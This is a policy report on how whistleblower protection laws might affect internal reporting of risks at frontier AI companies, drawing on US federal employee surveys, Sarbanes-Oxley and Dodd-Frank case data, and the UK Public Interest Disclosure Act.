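# Whistleblower protection law and internal reporting at AI companies

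## How a whistleblower law could change what happens inside a company

Whistleblowing means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger at one's workplace to someone who can act on it, inside or outside the organisation. Many countries forbid employers to punish workers for doing so. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines whistleblower protections as legal bars on retaliation against people, usually employees, who report wrongdoing in their organisation. The remedy normally comes after the retaliation. According to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research institute LawAI, the worker sues or complains to a government agency, and may win money or their old job back.

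Whistleblower laws may also affect cases that never reach court, because a company that cannot safely dismiss the person who raised a problem has more reason to deal with it. This matters for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, because their staff often see a risk before anyone outside does. Most of these workers also seem to start by telling their employer. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports them, reviewed whistleblowing cases from AI and the wider technology industry. In most cases, the worker had raised the concern internally first, and external reporting usually followed when that failed. The review would rarely include concerns that a manager quietly fixed, so the true share of concerns raised and resolved internally is probably higher than these cases suggest.

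Internal reporting means raising a concern with a manager, compliance team, hotline or board at one's own employer. External reporting means raising it with a public authority or another outside party. A recipient body is an authority that the law names to receive such reports. A protected disclosure is a report that meets a statute's conditions, which makes it unlawful to punish the person who made it. The conditions usually concern what is reported, who receives the report and the worker's grounds for believing it. An American engineer who reports a crime to a regulator may therefore be protected, but may lose that protection by giving the same facts to a newspaper.

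Retaliation is dismissal, demotion, threats or other harm to a worker for making a report. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) includes withheld promotions, punitive transfers and reduced duties, all of which are harder to prove than a dismissal. Speak-up culture is the extent to which staff expect that raising a concern will be safe and lead to action. It is distinct from the written policy, since a company can have an excellent policy that nobody would use.

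### The employee's choice

An employee who has found a problem can weigh what a report might achieve against what it might cost. In the simplest form, reporting is worthwhile if

p × V > q × L × u

Here p is the chance that the report leads to a fix, and V is the value the employee places on that fix, measured as the most personal wealth they would give up to see the problem fixed. The chance of retaliation is q, the loss it would bring is L, and the share of that loss the employee would never recover is u. All the terms are the employee's own estimates, and speak-up culture, in this notation, is what staff believe about p and q.

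Published pay data give a rough estimate of L, the loss from retaliation. Using self-reported figures, Ganz and Koch put median total pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity (shares or rights to shares). Suppose that retaliation costs one year's pay. Assume also, with probabilities invented for illustration, that a report has a 10% chance of leading to a fix and a 20% chance of leading to retaliation, and that 90% of the loss is never recovered. The expected cost of reporting is then 0.20 × $557,000 × 0.90, or $100,260. Because the chance of a fix is only 10%, reporting is worthwhile only if the employee values the fix at more than ten times that sum, about $1.0 million. Even someone who would give up $500,000 to have the danger removed would stay silent.

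### Five routes from statute to practice

A whistleblower law most directly reduces the loss a person can expect from speaking up. Back pay, reinstatement and legal fees reduce u, and the prospect of having to provide them may make an employer less willing to retaliate, which reduces q. Equity complicates this at AI companies. According to Ganz and Koch, existing statutes do not explicitly mention equity, although case law makes recovering it likely. If a court restored only salary, about half of the loss in the example would remain. They also doubt that ordinary damages deter companies rich enough to budget for them, and recommend fines set as a proportion of revenue.

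A law can also require the company to run an internal reporting channel. Ganz and Koch would require the channel to be anonymous and independent of executives and the legal team, with monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly summaries to directors. Anonymity lowers q, though not by much if only four people knew about the test result. The updates affect p, because someone has to write down what the company did. Who runs the channel also matters. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that OpenAI's channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against the complaint.

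The third route is the threat that an employee whose concern is ignored will report it outside the company. A manager deciding whether to delay a product launch weighs the cost of delay against the expected cost of a regulator hearing about the problem. Legal protection for external reports makes it more likely that the regulator will hear, and so raises p for the employee who complains internally. The threat can work even if nobody contacts the regulator, so its effect is hard to detect. It depends on the body receiving reports being able to understand a technical disclosure and act on it.

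A notice of rights changes only what employees believe about the terms of reporting. In AIWI's interviews for *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, one insider at a frontier company said they knew little about its procedures and felt uncomfortable asking. That discomfort is reasonable, because asking about the whistleblowing policy hints that one has something to report. A notice sent to everyone removes the need to ask, but an accurate notice of a weak law could persuade some employees to keep quiet.

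Finally, a statute can void contracts that silence staff. In 2024 OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign broad nondisclosure and non-disparagement terms or lose equity they had already earned (Bullock and Arnold, 2025). Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such terms against whistleblowers, but LawAI's guide still treats the contract as a strong deterrent because employees cannot know in advance what a court will do. Voiding the terms by statute removes the threatened equity from L, at least for employees who have heard that the terms are void.

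The table changes one term at a time from the starting case. The contract row assumes the employer could take back four years of an employee's earned equity, valued at half of $557,000 a year.

| Route | Main term moved | Illustrative change | Value of the fix needed before reporting is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower cost to the speaker | u (also q) | 90% to 50% | $1.0 million to $557,000 |
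| Mandatory internal channel | p (also q) | 10% to 20% | $1.0 million to $501,000 |
| Threat of external reporting | p | 10% to 15% | $1.0 million to $668,000 |
| Notice of rights | the employee's estimates | believed u falls from 90% to a true 50% | $1.0 million to $557,000 |
| Voiding silencing contracts | L | $1.67 million to $557,000 | $3.0 million to $1.0 million |

Because the terms multiply, the routes reinforce one another. The better remedy and the internal channel together bring the figure down to about $279,000. For the same reason, legal protection alone is of little use to staff who expect the company to do nothing. If they put the chance of a fix at 1%, the figure starts at $10 million, and cutting the unrecovered loss to 50% still leaves it above $5.5 million.

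### What could count as evidence

Written policies are the easiest evidence to collect, but also the easiest to overinterpret. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Microsoft 75% for a "strong speak-up culture" because the company had an established whistleblower mechanism. The supporting quotation came from Microsoft's own framework, so the score reflects a written policy rather than the company's culture. AIWI is more careful with its own ratings, which cover only how openly companies publish their policies, not whether the systems work. A dated policy is still useful evidence because it can show whether a company changed its rules before or after a law arrived.

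Counts of reports are an ambiguous measure of behaviour because they can rise whether a company is getting worse or better. Leaving false alarms aside, the number of reports is the number of problems multiplied by the share that staff report. A company with 100 problems a year whose staff report 20% of them gets 20 reports. If it gets 25 the next year, problems could have risen to 125 with staff still reporting 20%, or fallen to 50 with staff reporting half because they trust the channel more.

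A laboratory experiment can separate changes in misconduct from changes in reporting, because the experimenter sees both. In *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection* (Wallmeier and Promann, 2025), 147 students played managers, employees and third parties. A manager could embezzle money at the third party's expense, the employee could report it, and the manager then chose whether to entrust money to the employee. Without protection, managers embezzled in 41% of their decisions and employees filed reports in 40% of cases. When employees had both anonymity and a guarantee against financial loss, embezzlement fell to 8% but reports rose to 58%, so the reports alone would have wrongly suggested that misconduct had increased.

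Many of the extra reports were false. The share of employees willing to report an honest manager rose from 13% to 54%, in a game where a false report cost the employee nothing and secured their payoff. Managers also became less trusting, sending money 17% of the time, compared with 34% when employees had only anonymity. Real whistleblowers face much harsher conditions, so the size of the increase in false reports probably does not carry over to companies.

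Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, got a less encouraging result from a game with one more player, a prosecutor who decided whether to investigate. Protecting employees from dismissal again produced more reports, but prosecutors became less responsive to them, and the predicted gains in detection and deterrence did not appear. False claims could not fully explain the prosecutors' reluctance. In Wallmeier and Promann's game every report triggered an investigation, which seems the most likely reason protection deterred misconduct there but mostly failed to in the game with a prosecutor. If so, a company's report count could rise while p falls.

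Retaliation rates have a similar defect, because where threats work, nobody reports and the employer has nobody to punish. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models a wrongdoer who can threaten to retaliate if an authority intervenes. If the authority acts on every complaint, and only on complaints, the wrongdoer can tell when someone has talked. The authority does better if it sometimes investigates without a complaint and sometimes holds off after one. The working-paper version, *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014), gives a rule of thumb, which is to get people to complain first and scale up enforcement afterwards. On that view, a low complaint rate is a poor sign until one knows that staff feel free to complain. Recorded retaliation also misses the kind that one of AIWI's interviewees expected, "subtle,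 indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination".

Staff surveys come closest to measuring speak-up culture. AIWI and Coventry University designed an anonymous survey for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, with questions about awareness, barriers and channels. Respondents volunteer and don't have to name their employer, so the results should be more useful for describing the industry than for comparing companies.

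The most useful outcomes to measure are how many concerns led to a fix, how quickly, and whether the danger went away. Mechtenberg and colleagues note that field data typically do not show how much misbehaviour goes undetected. Catastrophic risks are even harder to study because the event may never have happened. No single measure will settle whether a law has changed what happens inside companies. A persuasive case would combine more reports, a steady share that investigators confirm, less fear in surveys and faster fixes. These changes would have to appear at companies the law covers and not at similar companies it leaves out.

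### What the fraud statistic shows

Advocates of whistleblower laws often say that whistleblowing exposes about 40% of fraud. Ganz and Koch call protections "extremely effective" because in other industries "they surface 40% of fraud", compared with 16.5% for internal audits. The latest figures of this kind are in *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners. Of 2,402 cases its members had investigated, tips led to detection in 43%, the same share as in 2024, and internal audits in 15%.

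The figure is accurate, but it measures tips, and the ACFE survey does not show that whistleblower laws increase them. Employees supplied only 55% of the tips, or roughly 24% of cases, while customers, vendors and others sent many of the rest. Mechtenberg and colleagues cite a lower figure from a study of large American corporations between 1996 and 2004, in which employee whistleblowers uncovered 17% of the frauds. The ACFE cases come from 143 countries and territories with very different laws, and the survey does not compare detection rates under those laws. It also excludes frauds that nobody discovered. Tips have been the leading detection method in every edition since 1996, six years before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act extended protection to staff of listed American companies, so many people evidently give tips whether or not a statute protects them.

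The survey has more data on internal channels, but this evidence is also weak. Victim organisations with a hotline had a median loss of $100,000, against $150,000 for those without. Organisations with hotlines also tend to be larger and to have other controls, so the hotline may explain little of the difference. ACFE reports that employees with fraud-awareness training were more than twice as likely to submit a successful tip. It infers this from the fact that 71% of employee whistleblowers had received training and 29% had not. But 67% of all the victim organisations trained their employees, so trained people would have made up about two thirds of the whistleblowers even if training had no effect.

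### Why AI is a hard case

Much whistleblower protection covers only reports of lawbreaking, but many of the dangers that worry AI employees break no law. California's general statute, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects workers who report a violation of any law or regulation, internally or to the government. LawAI's guide gives the example of an employee whose tests show that a model can give extremely effective help to someone trying to make a bioweapon. If the company releases the model anyway, section 1102.5 does not protect an employee who reports the release unless it violates a law or regulation. Bommasani and colleagues made a related point in June 2025 about a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy. California's SB 53 has since extended protection to some employees who report some catastrophic risks. Ganz and Koch prefer the broader test in New York's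 law, which covers dangers to public health and safety.

Another difficulty is that safety researchers and red-teamers (staff who attack a model to find its weaknesses) report hazards as part of their job. Ganz and Koch warn that an employer may argue that such a person was only doing that job and so made no protected disclosure. This overlap also makes counts of internal reports hard to interpret, since a company could log every failed safety test as a report, or none of them.

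An engineer dismissed by a frontier AI company can surely find other well-paid work, but perhaps not the same kind of work or equity, because there are few such companies. AIWI's survey names six, and Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, counted 12 that had published a safety framework by May 2025. Three years without comparable pay would put $1.67 million at stake and, on the starting assumptions, raise the value the employee must place on a fix to $3.0 million. Dismissal can also end a foreign employee's visa, and with it the right to stay in the country and the practical chance of pursuing a claim in court.

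The group of employers is also too small for most statistical tests of a law's effect. The remaining options are to compare what particular employers did before and after a statute or scandal, and to use evidence from industries where protection is older and the numbers are larger.

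## United States: federal employees, Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank

The US civil service has an unusually long record of how employees behaved as their whistleblower law changed. The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 barred federal agencies from punishing employees for disclosing lawbreaking, mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Congress later concluded that the Act had not encouraged reports or prevented reprisals, and strengthened it with the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989. According to *Survey of Federal Employees on Misconduct and Protection From Reprisal* (1992), by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, the new law lowered the burden of proof for employees who alleged reprisal. It also made the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates such claims, independent, and gave employees wider rights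 to a hearing when that office could not obtain relief.

The Merit Systems Protection Board holds the hearings and also studies the civil service. It surveyed federal employees about whistleblowing in 1980, 1983, 1992 and 2010, and published the results in *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984), *Whistleblowing in the Federal Government* (1993) and *Blowing The Whistle* (2011). The surveys count threats as reprisal and rely on employees' own accounts, which the board did not investigate.

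| Survey | Responses | Saw wrongdoing in the past year | Observers who reported it | Reporters identified as the source | Identified reporters who perceived reprisal or threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 8,592 | 45% | 30% | 76% | 20% |
| 1983 | 4,897 | 25% | 31% | 59% | 23% |
| 1992 | 13,432 | 18% | 50% | 53% | 37% |
| 2010 | about 42,000 | 11% | little changed | 43% | 36% |

The percentages for 1983 cover only the 14 agencies that also took part in 1980. The figures for the whole executive branch are a fairer comparison with 1992. In 1983, 23% of all executive branch employees saw wrongdoing, 30% of those reported it, and 24% of reporters who were identified perceived reprisal. The sharp fall in observed wrongdoing after 1980 may be partly due to a change in the questionnaire. Respondents in 1980 began with a list of ten activities, while those in 1983 first had to answer a general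 yes-or-no question.

### Federal employees before and after 1989

On the whole, matters did not improve between the first two surveys, while employees were getting used to the 1978 Act. Both surveys came after the Act, so they cannot show what it changed. The share of observers who reported stayed at about 30%. Among those who did not report, the share who cited fear of reprisal rose from 20% to 37%, and in both years 53% said that nothing would be done. A larger share of those who did report went unidentified. The Merit Systems Protection Board suggested that legal protections alone might not be able to achieve what Congress had hoped.

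Reporting then rose from 30% of observers in 1983 to 50% in 1992, and most of it was internal. In 1992, 36% of observers told their immediate supervisor and 20% told someone higher up, while 2% went to Congress and fewer than 1% went to the Office of Special Counsel or the press. Among those who saw a danger to public health or safety being tolerated, 78% reported it, compared with 35% of those who saw someone use an official position for personal benefit. This is encouraging for AI companies, where concerns would often involve such a danger, but the 78% figure is based on only about 110 people.

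The Merit Systems Protection Board thought the 1989 Act had probably helped, but few employees knew what it did. In a 1992 General Accounting Office survey of 1,055 federal employees, 83% were at least somewhat aware that a law protected whistleblowers, but 73% had little or no idea how. Only 24% recalled receiving anything from their agency about their rights, usually a memo or pamphlet, and slightly more had got information from newspapers.

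The board's own survey supports the same conclusion. About 87% of observers said their agency had not told them their rights, and those who reported were no more likely to have been told than those who stayed silent. Observers who believed the rights would help were more likely to report only if they also knew their rights well. This may mean that a notice of rights can work if people absorb it, but employees who had already decided to report would also have had a reason to read up on the law.

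Agencies had meanwhile changed their own practices, which could explain part of the rise. Every agency that answered the board had a hotline to its inspector general, the official who investigates misconduct within an agency. Of 24 personnel directors, 19 said their agency gave some training that at least touched on reporting, though mostly in induction sessions that covered many other subjects. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission went further by letting staff submit written professional views that differed from the prevailing one. Management would evaluate each submission and tell the employee its decision. A safety researcher at an AI company who thinks a test result should delay a release has a similar disagreement, and could raise it under such a system without accusing anyone of breaking a rule.

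Miceli, Rehg, Near and Ryan (1999), in *Can Laws Protect Whistle-Blowers?*, treated the surveys of 1980, 1983 and 1992 as a naturally occurring field experiment. The experiment had no control group, because Congress strengthened the law for the whole federal workforce at once. The surveys on either side of the 1989 Act were also nine years apart, long enough for budgets, management fashions and the workforce itself to change. Comparing American states partly avoids this problem, because only some states had whistleblower statutes. *Explaining the Whistle-Blowing Process*, a 1993 review in the journal *Organization Science*, drew on such a comparison and on studies of federal employees. It concluded that legal sanctions had been "singularly unsuccessful in encouraging whistle-blowing", and that organisations' own formal procedures had done somewhat better. The review appeared shortly before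 the board published the rise in reporting.

### Why retaliation rose with reporting

Perceived retaliation also rose, from 24% of identified reporters in 1983 to 37% in 1992. Because the reporting rate increased too, the share of observers who reported wrongdoing and perceived reprisal grew faster than either rate. Of every 1,000 employees who saw wrongdoing, roughly 42 reported it, were identified and perceived reprisal in 1983, compared with about 98 in 1992.

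The rate of reprisal can rise even if managers become no more vindictive. Suppose that 100 people who have seen wrongdoing work in tolerant offices, where 10% of those who report it suffer reprisal, and another 100 work in hostile offices, where 50% do. If 50 people report from the tolerant offices and 10 from the hostile ones, the overall rate of reprisal is 17%. If a new law then leads 40 more people in the hostile offices to report, the rate rises to 30%, although managers behave as they did before. So a law that persuades frightened employees to report will tend to raise the recorded rate of retaliation, at least at first.

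Managers may also have changed how they retaliated. In 1992 the most common reprisals were shunning, verbal harassment and poor performance appraisals, each experienced by nearly half of the victims. Since 1983, the share of victims who received poor appraisals had risen from 21% to 47%, while transfers, suspensions and demotions had become less common. The Merit Systems Protection Board suspected that some managers had switched to reprisals they could get away with, which would mean that the law had affected employers, but not in the way Congress intended.

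The 2010 survey complicates that account because formal reprisals had become more common again. Among people who perceived reprisal, the share reporting a suspension rose from 2.5% in 1992 to 14.7%, and the share reporting a demotion rose from 3.1% to 14.8%. Only about 400 people answered these questions, so the margin of error is about five points. Almost 9% said they had been fired, which the Merit Systems Protection Board called odd, since someone who had lost their job would normally not have received the questionnaire. For the same reason, the whole series of surveys undercounts the most severe retaliation.

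Retaliation nevertheless became rarer across the workforce. Multiplying the figures in the table's 1992 row implies that just under 2% of all employees had reported wrongdoing, been identified and perceived reprisal. By 2010 the share was about 1%. Identified reporters were as likely to perceive reprisal as before, but fewer employees saw wrongdoing and more of those who reported it stayed anonymous. Anonymity seems to have protected people better than the remedy did. Among employees who took action against a reprisal in 1992, 45% said doing so got them into more trouble, 44% said it made no difference and only 9% said the reprisal was withdrawn.

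Training had improved by 2010. The No Fear Act of 2002 required agencies to teach staff their rights, and 55% of respondents agreed that theirs had done so. Of these, 74% considered the protections adequate, compared with 14% of those who said they had received no training. The gap may not be due to training, because an employee who already trusts the agency is likely to answer both questions favourably. There is better evidence that employees used their rights more. The share of victims who took no action fell from 45% to 26%, and the share who complained to the Office of Special Counsel rose from 2% to 9%.

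None of this produced a strong speak-up culture. In 2010, 63% of employees said their agency actively encouraged them to report wrongdoing, but only 22% expected praise for it and 42% thought they could report without making their lives harder. The situation did not obviously improve afterwards. The Whistleblowers Blog reported that the share of federal employees who perceived reprisal for whistleblowing rose from 8.1% in 2010 to 14.3% in 2016. This is a separate measure that covers the whole workforce rather than identified reporters.

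The law also discouraged some of the most natural internal reports. In 2001 a federal appeals court held, in *Huffman v. Office of Personnel Management*, that telling a wrongdoer about their own misconduct did not count as a disclosure and so was not protected. An employee who first went to the manager responsible for the misconduct, as most workplaces would advise, could therefore have less protection than one who went to someone more senior. Congress reversed the rule in 2012. Anyone drafting a law for AI companies would have to decide whether to protect such reports, because the manager who approved a release may well be the first person to hear an engineer's objection to it.

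### What Sarbanes-Oxley asked of listed companies

Private-sector workers had only scattered protection until the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, which employees helped to expose. Congress responded with two measures in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The first requires the audit committee of every listed company, a group of independent directors who oversee its accounts, to set up internal procedures for receiving, keeping and handling complaints about accounting and auditing. Employees must be able to submit these complaints confidentially and anonymously. A company that fails to comply can lose its stock exchange listing.

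This was an important change because an employee who suspects the finance director can now complain to people the finance director answers to. But a company can satisfy the duty by hiring a hotline vendor and putting the number in a handbook. The Act sets no deadline for a reply and does not require the company to tell the employee what happened, and the duty covers only complaints about accounting and auditing.

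The other measure gives employees a remedy if they face retaliation for reporting suspected securities fraud, certain other frauds or breaches of securities rules to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress, so a purely internal report counts. The employee complains first to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which investigates and can order reinstatement with back pay. Either side can then take the case to an administrative law judge, and an employee who has waited 180 days without a final decision can go to federal court.

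One whistleblower advocate called the Act "the promised land", and on paper its burden of proof favours the employee. The employee has to show only that the report was a contributing factor in the dismissal or other harm. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway.

Few employees won their Sarbanes-Oxley cases in the Act's first three years. Moberly (2007), in *Unfulfilled Expectations*, collected all of the more than 700 decisions from that period, not just the published ones. Employees filed 491 complaints. OSHA resolved 361 of them and found for the employee in 13 (3.6%). Administrative law judges heard 93 appeals and found for the employee in six (6.5%).

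Most of the losing claims failed before anyone considered whether the employer had retaliated. OSHA rejected about two thirds of its cases on legal grounds, and the judges rejected 95% of theirs. Missing the deadline for complaining, then only 90 days, accounted for a third of the losses before judges. Some employees worked for a private subsidiary or contractor of a listed company, or had reported fraud in general rather than fraud on shareholders. In cases that reached the question of causation, employees won 55.6% of the time before judges but only 10.7% before OSHA. Moberly concluded that OSHA was misapplying the employee-friendly standard of proof, and thought its regulations and tight budget contributed.

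The pattern continued for some years. According to the Center for Public Integrity (2011), an investigative news organisation, OSHA upheld 21 Sarbanes-Oxley complaints between 2002 and May 2011 and dismissed 1,211. If this count is compatible with Moberly's, OSHA upheld only about eight complaints in the nearly six years after the period Moberly studied. These counts leave out settlements, and employers have most reason to settle the cases they expect to lose. A claimant with a strong case therefore had a better chance than the roughly 2% implied here, but the counts do not show how much better.

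Congress and the courts have since fixed several of the defects that Moberly identified. In 2010 Congress doubled the deadline to 180 days and extended the Act to subsidiaries whose accounts a listed company consolidates with its own. The Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that the Act also covers employees of a listed company's private contractors, and confirmed in 2024 that an employee does not have to prove retaliatory intent.

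In its first years, though, the remedy could have done little to change the calculation of an employee who knew the odds. The engineer in the earlier example stood to lose $557,000 and expected to recover 10% of it. An employee who went by the early record would have expected to recover only 3.6%, even assuming full compensation in every successful case. But employees may not have known the odds, and employers may have feared an expensive case even when they expected to win it. Moberly's study measures what happened to people who filed claims, and has no information on managers who decided against a dismissal because a claim was possible.

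For AI companies, the larger limitation is the subject matter the law covers. Sarbanes-Oxley protects an engineer's internal report about a dangerous model only if the engineer also reasonably believes that the company is committing one of the listed frauds or breaking securities rules, perhaps by misleading investors about the danger. Other federal laws leave similar gaps because Congress wrote them industry by industry. The Congressional Research Service's *Whistleblower Protections Under Federal Law* describes 18 such statutes for private-sector workers, with procedures that differ across areas such as trucking and defence contracting.

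### What hotline records can tell

Listed companies have to keep records of complaints, so researchers should be able to test whether an active internal channel does any good. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) uses nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. The data came from NAVEX Global, which supplies reporting systems to more than half of the Fortune 500, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. The reports covered harassment and other personnel matters, workplace safety, theft and business integrity as well as accounting.

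The researchers did not see names or the text of individual reports. They measured how actively each company's staff used its reporting system, partly by the number of reports, and tested whether heavier use predicted more or less legal trouble later. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives the main results of an earlier version of the study, based on about 900 companies. Companies with use one standard deviation higher had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%. Heavier use was also associated with fewer and smaller government fines, according to a summary of the published study by U4, an anti-corruption research centre.

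These results help to clarify what report counts mean. If differences in misconduct explained most of the variation, companies with many reports should have faced more lawsuits, but they faced fewer. This suggests that a high number of reports is more often a sign that people are willing to report than that misconduct is widespread. A board that treats an absence of reports as good news is probably making a mistake.

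It is less certain that the hotline prevented lawsuits. Companies with active systems were also older and more profitable, and companies with weak governance or more signs of managed earnings used their systems less. Good managers might encourage reports and also avoid lawsuits for other reasons, such as treating staff decently or keeping honest books. Stubben and Welch's explanation, that reports let management deal with problems early, is plausible. It would be more convincing with evidence that lawsuits fell after something outside management's control increased reporting.

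The study provides even less evidence about the law's effect, because every company in it was already subject to Sarbanes-Oxley and had to offer a reporting channel. It compares companies whose channels were used heavily with those whose channels were used lightly. It does suggest a limit of the Act, which required companies to offer a channel but did not ensure that employees used it. Use varied widely among companies under the same legal duty, and heavier use was associated with fewer lawsuits. A law that requires an AI developer to open a hotline may likewise have little effect if staff have no reason to call it.

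It is also unclear how far the result extends to rare and extreme risks. Lawsuits over harassment or accounting are common enough that researchers can count them and companies can learn from their mistakes. A developer might handle hundreds of personnel complaints well and still overrule the one report about a dangerous model, particularly if acting on it would delay a major release.

### Dodd-Frank's rewards and the employers' objection

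The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 kept the Sarbanes-Oxley protections and added financial awards for whistleblowers. A person who voluntarily gives original information to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, can receive 10–30% of what the government collects if the sanctions exceed $1 million. A $10 million penalty would therefore bring an award of $1 million to $3 million. For the engineer in the earlier example, a 10% chance of a $1 million award would almost cover the $100,260 expected cost of reporting. Only people whose information reaches the SEC can receive an award.

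While the SEC was writing its rules, companies argued that the awards would lead employees to take valuable information straight to the government instead of reporting it internally, and that employees might even let a fraud grow to increase the award. Companies said they would lose the chance to correct problems early. Many wanted the SEC to make internal reporting a condition of any award.

The SEC took seriously the concern that whistleblower awards would lead employees to bypass internal reporting, but it refused to make internal reporting a condition of an award. Instead, it gave employees incentives to report internally first. If an employee reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats the report as if it had received it on the day of the internal report. If the company investigates and passes its findings to the SEC, the employee can receive credit for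 everything the company found. Using the internal channel can also increase the size of the award. The SEC also adopted Rule 21F-17, which forbids companies to impede employees who want to contact it.

The usual reply to the objection cites the SEC's figures on award recipients, which at first sight seem to settle the matter. According to the SEC's annual report for 2017, almost 62% of recipients to date were current or former employees of the company they reported. Almost 83% of those employees had first raised their concerns internally, or had understood that a supervisor or compliance officer already knew.

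The 83% figure is limited evidence. The SEC had received more than 22,000 tips by then and paid fewer than 50 people, so the figure describes only about two dozen employees. They may not be typical, since an employee who has already pursued a complaint within the company may have better documents, and so a better chance of an award, than someone who reports only a suspicion. The figure also includes people who never reported internally because they believed that management knew. Since the rules reward internal reporting, claimants have a reason to describe an ambiguous conversation with a supervisor as a report.

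Selection can also work in the other direction, because the SEC, like AIWI, rarely hears of concerns that an employer has fixed. For example, 90 of 100 employees might report internally while ten go directly to the SEC. If the company resolves 80 of the 90 internal complaints and the ten employees with unresolved complaints then go to the SEC, only half of the SEC's 20 whistleblowers will have reported internally first, although 90% of the employees did.

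More fundamentally, the objection was about a change, and there is no earlier period to compare with the figure for award recipients. The share might be 83% today but have been 95% without the rewards. A better test would track internal reports at the same companies before and after 2011, and compare them with reports at private companies to which the rewards seldom apply. Hotline vendors hold records that could support such a study. Stubben and Welch found no evidence that companies with more heavily used internal reporting systems had more reports to regulators. That is mildly reassuring for employers, but the finding compares companies with one another and does not isolate the effect of an award.

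Surveys of federal employees give some further reason to doubt that cash awards would stop people from reporting internally. When the Merit Systems Protection Board asked federal employees in 1992 what would encourage them to report, only 10% called a cash award very important, while 96% said the same of a danger to people's lives. In 2010, 16% called a cash award important. People tend to describe their own motives generously, and these employees were not considering awards of several million dollars. Still, an AI researcher worried about a catastrophe presumably wants to prevent it, and persuading the employer is often the quickest way.

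### How *Digital Realty v. Somers* changed the incentive

Dodd-Frank also created a remedy for retaliation that is more generous than the one in Sarbanes-Oxley. For several years courts disagreed about whether employees who had reported only internally could use it. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty Trust, said the company had dismissed him after he reported suspected securities violations to senior management. He had not reported them to the SEC. In 2018 the Supreme Court held unanimously that he was not a whistleblower under Dodd-Frank, because the Act defines a whistleblower as a person who provides information to the SEC.

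| | Sarbanes-Oxley | Dodd-Frank after 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Report that earns protection | To a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress | To the SEC, before the retaliation |
| Where the claim starts | OSHA | Federal court |
| Time to bring it | 180 days | Generally six years |
| Back pay | The amount lost | Twice the amount lost |

An AI engineer who lost a year's pay of $557,000 and won in full could recover up to $557,000 more under Dodd-Frank than under Sarbanes-Oxley, though whether back pay includes equity is open to argument. The engineer would also not have to file a complaint with OSHA first, and would have years rather than months to find a lawyer. These advantages apply only if the engineer contacted the SEC before the employer retaliated, which is hard to time for someone who does not expect retaliation.

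The ruling therefore gave cautious employees a reason to report to the SEC from the start. They had no reason to stop reporting internally, because an employee who has already told the SEC can bring a Dodd-Frank claim even if the employer retaliated for an internal complaint and did not know about the SEC report. A lawyer would sensibly advise doing both, perhaps on the same day. The company still hears about the problem, but it may lose the chance to investigate before a regulator is involved.

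Employers had warned that Dodd-Frank would draw reports away from their internal channels, but an employer then won a case that left employees who report only internally with less protection. It is uncertain how many employees went to the SEC as a result. Tips to the SEC rose from about 4,500 in the 2017 fiscal year to about 5,300 in 2018, then stayed near that level in 2019. The ruling may have contributed to the increase, but tips had already been rising for years, and the totals include investors and other outsiders whom the ruling did not affect.

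Much of the American evidence is about fraud claims and litigation. Moberly's win rates show how officials treated employees who had already suffered some harm, and the SEC's figures cover a few people whose information led to large penalties, so neither shows whether managers listened to reports. The hotline study has data on practice inside companies, but it doesn't compare practice before and after a law, and the outcomes it measures are mainly lawsuits, settlements and fines. Only the federal surveys have data on internal reporting before and after a change in legal protection, and they cover government agencies. Although it has little to do with law, their most useful result for an AI company is probably that the most common reason for silence in 1980, 1983 and 1992 was the belief that nothing would be done.

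## Britain: the 1998 disclosure law and the rules for banks

Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 lets workers in most industries claim compensation if their employer punishes them for reporting wrongdoing. In 2016 the financial regulators began requiring banks and insurers to run a reporting channel and answer to a regulator for how well it works. Staff at a bank and at a software company have the same right to sue, but only the bank must have a reporting channel in place before a dispute arises. Comparing the two is a rough but useful way to see what such a requirement adds to the right to sue.

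### How the 1998 Act works

The Act followed a run of disasters. Protect, Britain's main whistleblowing charity, wrote in its letter *UK whistleblowing law is stuck in 1998* (2025) that the Clapham rail crash, the Piper Alpha oil platform fire and the *Herald of Free Enterprise* ferry sinking all exposed workplaces where staff were afraid to raise safety concerns. Parliament wrote the new protections into the Employment Rights Act 1996, which applies in England, Scotland and Wales.

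To be protected, a worker must first make a qualifying disclosure. The worker must reasonably believe that the report is in the public interest and shows a kind of wrongdoing listed in the statute. *Whistleblowing*, the government's April 2026 guidance for bodies that receive reports, lists crimes, breaches of legal obligations, miscarriages of justice, dangers to health and safety, environmental damage, sexual harassment, and the concealment of any of these. The wrongdoing can be past, present or likely to happen.

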